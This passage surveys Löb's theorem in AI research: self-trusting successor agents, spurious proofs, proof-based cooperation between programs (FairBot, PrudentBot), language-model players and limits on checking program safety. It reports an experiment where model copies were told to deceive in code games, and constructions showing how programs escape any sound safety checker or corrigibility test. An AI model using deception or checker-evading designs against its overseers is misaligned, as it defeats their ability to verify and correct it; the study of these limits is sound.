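The rule is safe only if the original theory is sound. In that case, the extended theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so an agent using the extension may do anything that a proof of 0 = 1 would permit.

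Weaver's rule also doesn't cover a successor that acts for itself, since the agent must then vouch in advance for everything the successor might do. For this case, Weaver requires each agent to prove only that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that the agent will succeed. "Assertible" is repeated κ₁ times for the first agent and κ₂ times for the next, with each number one less than the one before. No contradiction follows, because any proof uses only finitely many of these numbers, and ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list. The numbers must again be nonstandard, since ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever. A simpler option is to let the successor prove theorems but never act.

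In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probabilities instead. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P. If P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Let λ be the sentence "P(λ) is below 1/2". If P(λ) were below 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that statement, which is λ itself, so P(λ) would be 1. If P(λ) were above 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to λ being false, so P(λ) would be 0. P(λ) must therefore be exactly 1/2. The system assigns probability 1 to P(λ) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability 1/2 to P(λ) being below 1/2. This small uncertainty about its own probabilities is enough to avoid a contradiction, and Christiano and colleagues proved that such a P exists.

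However, P is coherent and assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, so no program can compute it. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this system is also subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, drops one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. Philosophers and game theorists often describe an agent by a logic of belief, in which "the agent believes φ" plays the role of □φ. The counterpart of C3 is *positive introspection*: an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. The usual logic assumes this and also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. For an agent that can consider self-referential sentences, these assumptions clash:

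1. The logic proves that the agent doesn't believe 0 = 1.
2. It therefore proves "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
3. The agent believes everything the logic proves, so it believes the sentence in line 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, it believes 0 = 1.

Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it does. Instead, one logic requires that when an agent believes something, its beliefs don't rule out that it *knows* it. The other requires only that the agent's knowledge doesn't rule this out.

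A program that searches for proofs in T can't avoid the problem this way, because C3 holds for every theory that can follow a calculation. The knowledge half of Ahrenbach's logics also leads to a separate contradiction. In both logics, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Let σ be the sentence "the agent does not know σ". If the agent knew σ, then σ would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know σ. This proves σ, so the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it does not use positive introspection. The belief half avoids the contradiction because beliefs may be false.

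### Proofs about one's own action

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that has no successor and is only deciding what to do now. A standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code, looks for proofs about how much each choice will get it, and acts on the first comparison it proves. Let φ be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

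1. Suppose T proves φ, and the agent finds this proof before any proof of a different comparison. It then takes the $5.
2. The first half of φ is true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in formal logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.
3. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T proves φ.

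The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. T has proved nothing false, since φ is true of an agent that takes the $5. Researchers call such a proof *spurious*. Whether an agent acts on a spurious proof depends on the order in which it searches. For an agent with limited time, the argument requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

One remedy is to have the agent first search for a proof that it will not take some action, and take that action if it finds one. If T is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action and make the conclusion false. But T can't prove that the agent never finds one, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. T therefore can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, and the argument for φ fails.

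*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma here: agents that go along with proofs about their own actions are open to spurious proofs, while agents that may defy them face the *troll bridge* problem. Suppose an agent would benefit from crossing a bridge and follows these rules:

1. If T proves "I will not cross", cross.
2. Otherwise, if T proves "if I cross, the bridge will blow up", stay.
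3. Otherwise, cross.

A troll under the bridge blows it up if, and only if, the agent crosses because of rule 1. If T is consistent, that never happens, so crossing is safe. Let X be the statement "if I cross, the bridge will blow up", and suppose T proves X. Then the agent can't reach rule 3, so if it crosses, it does so by rule 1, and the bridge blows up. So if T proves X, X is true. This argument can be carried out in T, so by Löb's theorem T proves X. The agent therefore doesn't cross a safe bridge, because its own theory might be inconsistent.

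### Whether learning agents need proofs

Hibbard objects that AI systems began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about the world must first assume probabilities for what it will observe and for the reliability of its own memory. These assumptions are arbitrary, so Hibbard considers the resulting proofs no more reliable than statistical calculations. An agent can prove things without depending on observation only in pure mathematics.

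Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it is a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code. They expect a self-improving system to use logic when it needs very high confidence in some property of that code. Small risks add up over many rewrites. If each of a million rewrites has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fatal error, the chance that all of them go well is only about 37%. It would take about 3 million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk of a single rewrite is that low.

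The risks need not add up like this if they shrink fast enough. If the first rewrite has a 0.5% chance of failure and each later one has half the risk of the one before, an endless chain still succeeds with probability at least 99%. But the agent needs a source for these probabilities and a reason to trust them. Logical inductors come to trust their own later probabilities without relying on Löb's theorem, but only in the long run.

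*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which each one raises the agent's score on a test of limited length but lowers its true performance. The paper also proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. As in the short proof of Rice's theorem, a proposed update can run the gate on itself and then behave in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Picking just one improvement from a list of proposals is no easier, because the program that writes the list can include such an update.

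*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical design for self-improvement, in which a system doesn't have to verify itself exactly and needs to trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period. This avoids the Löbian obstacle by giving up the guarantee for an unlimited future that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

### Tiling without proofs, and with later ones

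Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents approve any action that provably meets the goal. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead studies agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. This definition also covers people who trust an AI system, and an AI system that is content to let people correct it.

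Many ordinary agents want to modify themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that decides afresh will refuse. Such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* has no reason to do this, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

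In one version of this theory, the agent chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Every policy that involves a self-rewrite is then matched by another that behaves the same way and earns the same reward without rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to trust a later decision.

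In an earlier version, the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives a 90% chance to its other choice being red, then pressing red is worth $4.50 and pressing green $1, so it presses red. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues first rule this out by assuming that whenever a policy is better overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. They admit that the agent's self-trust then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then replace this assumption with narrower ones. Each rewrite may change only one other action, and the agent expects that the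 action it would calculate to be best in that situation will be at least as good as any it could fix now.

Amin's recent paper *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof each time they change their own code. People could then prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing. The designers vouch for the theory, and the program never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

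The 2025 blog post *Working through a small tiling result* applies a similar idea to an agent that has to approve its own successors. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and every program in any chain of its successors does too. A program that accepts Y only if T proves that Y is good can't accept itself, because T would have to prove that every program T proves to be good is in fact good. For a program that refuses chocolate, this amounts to T proving its own consistency.

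The remedy is to redefine a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T *proves* are good in this same new sense. The agent accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. To show that the agent is good, T has to prove only the trivial statement that if T proves Y good, then T proves Y good. The agent therefore accepts itself as a successor, as well as the original program that couldn't accept itself. If T is sound, every program in the chain will take the chocolate, but only someone who trusts T can conclude this. The method is brittle. For example, the agent rejects a harmless program whose rule is to accept Y when T proves that a proof of Y's goodness exists.

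The new definition works for chocolate because every program in the chain has to take it. For the button, which needs only one press, the same approach brings back the procrastination paradox. A program would be good if it presses the button now or hands over to a successor that T proves to be good. If a program B never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself, then by this definition B is good exactly when T proves that B is good. T therefore proves "if T proves that B is good, then B is good", and by Löb's theorem it proves that B is good.

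## Players that read each other's source code

Löb's theorem stops an agent from vouching in advance for a successor's proofs, but it can also help two strangers to cooperate if each can read the other's program. The standard setting is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs:

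| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary players both defect and get 1 each. In the *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other program and outputs an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

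A natural program to submit would cooperate exactly when its opponent will cooperate with it. Following this rule requires deciding what an arbitrary program will do, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. No program that always halts can follow the rule, even if every opponent halts too. Suppose a program F did. Let N be a program that runs F on N's own text and then does the opposite of F. If F cooperates with N, N defects, and if F defects, N cooperates, so F breaks the rule in both cases.

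A program can predict its opponent by running it, but if both programs do this, the simulations never end, as in matching pennies. The designs below replace the question "Will this program cooperate with me?" with an easier one.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz later found the same solution. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

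The comparison always ends, and it takes only as long as reading the two texts. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because being identical to a given text is a property of how a program is written. For the same reason, the program rejects opponents that behave as it does but have a different text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that a tiny irrelevant change, such as a new comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance.

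Looser comparisons are easy to exploit. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare their source code can support any outcome in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. For example, A might always cooperate while B cooperates only 60% of the time. A then gets 1.8 on average and B gets 3.4. A accepts this because B's program defects against any other program A might submit, which would leave A with at most 1.

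### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces "will cooperate" with "provably cooperates". Its agent FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The opponent can therefore get at most 3, and only by cooperating.

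When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome of a version of this match. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the programs would find no proof and would defect.

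Vladimir Slepnev first proved that the FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. As before, □φ means that the theory proves φ.

1. The first FairBot's rule gives □B → A, and the second's gives □A → B.
2. If the theory proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so by line 1 both are true. The theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
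3. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore has a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

A theory usually cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ" in advance. It can here because the FairBots act on a proof of φ in a way that makes φ true. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text, so they can even be written in different programming languages.

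Whether the agents cooperate depends on which action they try to prove. Critch and colleagues consider an agent that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two of these agents defect against each other, even though the agent seems more generous than FairBot because it never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations that cooperate only because neither can predict what the other will do may stop cooperating once they open their records to each other.

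FairBot cooperates if its theory proves that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. An ordinary program can't implement this rule. Provability is only semi-decidable, so a program searching for a proof that doesn't exist would run forever and never defect. The rule also relies on the theory being able to prove how the opponent will act, and FairBot wrongly defects against any opponent that would cooperate if the theory can't prove that it would.

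### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 where it could have got 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if two conditions hold:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

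CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition, but only because PrudentBot uses the stronger theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory would prove that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists amounts to proving the theory consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do for itself. Once the second condition holds, it follows from Löb's theorem that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

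PrudentBot makes the same assumption about its opponents as FairBot, but about two matches instead of one. If an opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot still wrongly rejects it when either fact is unprovable in the theory PrudentBot uses to check that fact.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make you much sicker, but you don't owe it a favour for not doing so, and you wouldn't infect your friends to repay it. Oesterheld's reason for caution is that an opponent might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. If the two are equally likely, defecting against CooperateBot yields 4 in one case and at most 1 in the other, for an average of at most 2.5, whereas cooperating with both programs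 yields 3.

### Matches that a program can work out

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot and PrudentBot *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. Provability logic, the logic of the symbol □, can express every modal agent's rule for choosing an action. The copy-only program is not a modal agent, because it can act differently towards two opponents that behave the same way but have different source code.

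Rice's theorem rules out a program that works out the result of every match between arbitrary programs. But a program can work out every match between two modal agents, even though their rules refer to unlimited searches for proofs. One method calculates the actions in stages:

- At stage 0, count every statement of the form "the theory proves φ" as true.
- At each later stage, count "Peano arithmetic proves φ" as true if φ came out true at every earlier stage.
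- For PA+1, do the same but ignore stage 0.

The actions stop changing after finitely many stages, and the final ones are the agents' actual actions. The table shows the first agent's action in each match, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
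| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |

The second row shows again why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If it used Peano arithmetic for both conditions, the C at stage 0 would make FairBot fail one of them at every later stage, and PrudentBot would defect against it.

PrudentBot has to look at how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with the agent, so it cannot tell them apart.

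No modal agent is best against all others. For any two that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### Proofs of limited length

Critch turned FairBot into a real program by limiting its search to proofs of at most k characters, so it always halts. It defects if it finds no proof. If k is 10, it defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than 10 characters.

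Löb's theorem doesn't bound the length of the proof it guarantees, so Critch proved a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the theory proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. The theory then proves that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. This general proof has a fixed length, and adapting it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, this adds about 333 characters in binary, so the adapted proof easily fits within the limit of k characters. Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore find the proof and cooperate.

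Critch proved that any two fair agents cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if their programs and limits differ. Roughly, an agent is fair if it cooperates whenever it could find a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a length that grows with the opponent's program.

The limit of k characters can keep the bounded FairBot from finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, even when one exists. This happens against N, a program that does the opposite of its opponent. If FairBot found a proof that N cooperates, it would cooperate and N would defect, so it finds no such proof. It therefore defects, and N cooperates. Peano arithmetic can prove that N cooperates by following the calculation, but every such proof has more than k characters. A FairBot with a higher limit has the same problem with its own version of N.

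The bounded FairBot relies on its opponent's cooperation being easy to verify, so it wrongly rejects cooperators with tangled code, and often those controlled by a large neural network. Its search can also be extremely slow. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters to try. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two programs that try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of the proof depend on how the opponent is written, so a faster search may recognise fewer opponents. In 2022 they left open whether two such programs could run on an ordinary computer.

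Even single matches can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues conjecture that when the bounded FairBot plays the seemingly generous agent with the reversed rule, FairBot defects and the other agent cooperates. Both programs always halt, so running them would reveal the outcome for any particular k, but for large k this would take far too long.

### Simulation that ends at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that does not use proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own source code as input and copies the result.

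If two such programs meet and ε is 0.1, each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain of simulations. The expected number of runs is 1/0.1 = 10, counting the first, and the chance of more than 50 is about 0.5%. The last run cooperates and all the others copy it, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

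A player who always defects against this program gets 4 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.3. Cooperating is better because it yields 3. With these payoffs, the program supports cooperation for any ε up to 2/3. Against DefectBot, it gets 0.9 on average instead of 1, and like FairBot, it fails to exploit CooperateBot.

The program runs its opponent's code without having to analyse it, so the opponent can be a neural network. The opponent must halt when it runs against this program, because otherwise the simulation never ends. The simulation uses as much computing time as the opponent does, which is considerable if the opponent is searching for proofs. The program can also wrongly reject an opponent that randomises, because one that cooperates 95% of the time may defect in the simulation and then cooperate in the actual game.

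With three players, a program that simulates both others starts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shorter lists with one or more numbers removed from the front. All the simulations stop at the same number on the list, so the process ends with probability 1.

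The computation can still take a very long time. If the eleventh number is the first below 0.1, three such programs that don't store repeated results need 4¹⁰, or about a million, runs to produce one player's action. The chance of needing at least that many is about 35%.

The method works best if no program's action depends on private random numbers, so the players need a way to punish programs that use them. By Rice's theorem, whether a program's output depends on these numbers is undecidable, so Cooper and colleagues check only whether the program reads them while it runs. With the shared list, their programs can support every outcome that gives each player strictly more than the others could hold them to. They proved that without the list, no simulation-based programs can support all the outcomes that comparing texts can.

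### Which programs cooperate with each other

A program that cooperates only with others of its own design would still require the players to agree in advance. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another. An agent from Critch and colleagues, which looks for a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", also cooperates with them.

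For a proof-based agent, meeting the simulating program is much like meeting a copy of itself. The simulating program either cooperates at once or copies the agent's move, so the agent can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. An agent that looks only for a proof of this conditional will then cooperate. FairBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates, which follows from the conditional by Löb's theorem.

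The simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it fails PrudentBot's second condition. Oesterheld therefore weakens the condition to require only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

The copy-only program cooperates with none of the others. This table gives the average payoff of the program in each row, with ε at 0.1 and θ at 0.9:

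| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Copy-only | FairBot or PrudentBot | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulating program | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter logical route to cooperation, which also works for groups. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. *Payor's lemma* is that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma then applies to a group whose members all cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

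| Line | The theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, C1 and C2 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4 and C1 |
| 6 | x | lines 5 and 3 |

C1 and C2 are the first two conditions on □ from the previous section. The lemma's proof doesn't need C3 or a specially built self-referential sentence, unlike the proof of Löb's theorem. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, proofs of group cooperation that use the lemma are roughly three times more efficient, in length and complexity, than those that use Löb's theorem.

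*Comparing Payor & Löb* criticises cooperation based on Löb's theorem as fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the players' theories can prevent it. This is a fair description of PrudentBot, which can't cooperate even with itself if it uses Peano arithmetic for both conditions. FairBots are less sensitive. Barasz and colleagues showed that two of them can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other, as long as the theories share a suitable common part.

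Löb's theorem also doesn't carry over to probabilities, since a player can be confident that its belief about x is accurate while considering x unlikely. Payor's lemma looks easier to extend. If it can be extended, players might cooperate based on probable beliefs about each other's code instead of proofs. But the article *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

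### Language models as players

Language models can read and write code, so researchers have begun to test how they handle these games. For *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The question is decidable because there are only ten rounds, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the right answers by running the programs.

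The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the programs. Its accuracy didn't fall when the researchers removed comments and gave the strategies uninformative names, and it was still 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that involve chance.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both copies submitted a program, the programs played ten rounds, and each copy could then read its opponent's code before writing its next program. Some copies had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

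The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that, they relied more on the record of play, and many became simple variants of tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. Either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

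The experiment shows that language models can write sensible strategies in response to each other's code. It is weaker evidence about program equilibrium, because tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when the players can't read each other's code. A one-shot game would be a better test, since cooperation would then depend on what each program can determine from the other's code.

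Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, cite Rice's theorem as an obstacle to verifying arbitrary opponents and instead use a language model as an approximate interpreter. The model reads the opponent's code and writes a program in response, then revises it using the results of games and software tests. Lin and colleagues report that this works in several coordination games and in a grid world where players forage together. Players in such tasks mostly want the same outcome, so misreading an opponent's code is less dangerous than in a prisoner's dilemma, where it could lead a program to cooperate with a defector. A language model can make that mistake, whereas FairBot never does if its theory is sound. An opponent that can run the same model could also find out what the model predicts the opponent will do, and then do the opposite.

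## A checker that decides whether any program is safe

The agents in the last two sections judged a successor or an opponent by finding proofs about its code. People would like to judge programs too, with a checker that decides whether any given program will ever do harm, so that they can run only the ones that pass. The ideal checker may read the code, run it for any length of time and use any mathematics, but it must always stop with the right answer.

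### Harm that depends on halting

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that no such checker exists. They assume the best case, in which people can state exactly what counts as harm. For any program T and input I, they build a program that does this:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Carry out a fixed procedure that harms people.

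Step 1 harms nobody, and the program reaches step 2 exactly when T halts on I, so the program is harmful exactly when T halts on I. A checker that could decide whether any program is harmful would therefore also decide the halting problem. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, used the same construction for *corrigibility*. Roughly, an agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down, and if any agents it creates do so too. Nayebi designs an agent with this property and then considers what happens if an attacker rewrites it. Proposition 4 states that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof takes any program P and constructs an agent that commits a single violation if P halts and otherwise stays idle. Deciding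 whether this agent ever commits a violation would therefore mean deciding whether P halts. The proof works even if the environment does nothing, so the difficulty comes entirely from the agent's code.

### Which verdicts people can confirm

These proofs show that no program gives the right verdict in every case. They leave open whether a program could at least confirm all the verdicts of one kind. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, answers this question for a gatekeeper that accepts any evidence a machine can check in finite time. The evidence might be the number of steps after which a program does something forbidden, or a formal proof about its code. Pérez-Acle examines three rules:

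| Rule | Can one confirm every violation? | Can one confirm every case of compliance? | Level of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes | no | Π₁ |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program reads | no | no | Π₂ |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no | Π₂ |

Running a program until it opens the safe confirms that it breaks the first rule. But no method can confirm compliance for every program that never opens the safe. If one could, then applying it to a program that runs T and then opens the safe would confirm that T never halts whenever that is true. Non-halting would then be semi-decidable. Since halting is already semi-decidable, halting would be decidable, which it is not.

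The second rule concerns confidentiality. The observer sees what the program publishes but not how long it takes, and can't tell whether a silent program has stopped. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as a report that begins with 0 for one memo and with 1 for the other. But another program might publish a 0 at once if it reads memo A, and if it reads memo B, run T first and publish a 0 only if T halts. The two reports differ exactly when T never halts, so a method that confirmed every leak would also confirm every case of non-halting. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because a program that runs T and then publishes its memo keeps the secret exactly when T never halts.

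Likewise, no checker can identify all the programs that break the third rule, or all those that obey it. A program that runs T before it answers any request leaves requests unanswered exactly when T never halts. A second program responds to request number n by running T for n steps, then loops forever if T has halted and answers otherwise. This program answers every request exactly when T never halts.

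A checker with an oracle for the halting problem could decide whether a program complies with the first rule, but not whether it complies with the other two, as the last column of the table shows.

### What a finite record settles

Pérez-Acle also proved a general theorem that explains the table. It applies to any group of programs whose membership depends only on what an observer can see the programs do. A finite record lists what a program has visibly done so far on finitely many inputs. A method can confirm every program in the group, and no others, exactly when some program can list a collection of finite records such that the group contains exactly the programs whose behaviour includes at least one of those records.

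"The program opened the safe" meets this condition, because a finite record can contain that event and nothing the program does later can undo it. "The program never opens the safe" does not, because any finite record in which the safe stays shut can continue into one where it opens. "The program answers every request" also fails, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests. The theorem closely resembles the Rice–Shapiro theorem, but it also covers actions a program takes before it halts or without ever halting.

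The silent program runs forever without doing anything visible. Any rule about visible behaviour either permits or forbids it. If the rule permits some programs and forbids others, no method can confirm the verdict for every program that the rule classes with the silent one, because a program that has done nothing so far may later do something that puts it in the other class. So no such rule is decidable.

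Pérez-Acle summarises the theorem by writing that checkable evidence "can only establish what a finite record settles". This is true of whole groups of programs but not of single ones. No finite record of a program's behaviour can establish that it will never open the safe, but reading its code is enough if the code contains no instruction for opening the safe. Another program might open the safe only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The machine-checked proof of that hypothesis, described in the first section, shows that this program is safe. Nobody has such a proof for a program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture instead. The theorem rules out only a single system of evidence that covers every safe program and no unsafe one.

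### The safe program that a sound checker misses

A sound checker never approves an unsafe program, but it must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. If it missed only finitely many, one could add them to the checker as a list, and the extended checker would approve every safe program, which no sound checker can do.

The recursion theorem provides an example. For any sound checker C, let Q be a program that does this:

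1. Obtain its own text.
2. Search for evidence that would make C approve Q.
3. If the search succeeds, open the safe.

If such evidence existed, Q would find it and open the safe, and C would have approved an unsafe program. Since C is sound, the evidence does not exist, so Q searches forever and never opens the safe. Q is therefore a safe program that C cannot approve. Q consists of C's code and a fixed amount of extra text, less than 1,000 characters in Pérez-Acle's examples. A sound checker of n bits therefore misses a safe program of about n bits.

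Q resembles the program G from the first section. Even with Q added to a list of approved programs, the checker misses a slightly longer program of the same kind.

It doesn't matter that C misses Q, because Q does nothing useful. A useful program could run the same search in the background, and C would then miss that program too. But a programmer who wants approval can leave the search out. The theorem doesn't show how often a checker would miss programs that people need.

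### From Rice's theorem to "unverifiable" AI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much broader conclusion from theorems of this kind. The main argument runs as follows:

1. A system with general intelligence must be able to carry out any computation.
2. Whether a system is safe depends on what it does, and some programs are safe while others are not.
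3. By Rice's theorem, no method decides such a property for every program.
4. Restricting the system to finite computers doesn't help. The guarantee would have to hold on every possible finite computer, and by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no method can decide in general whether a statement is true of all finite structures.
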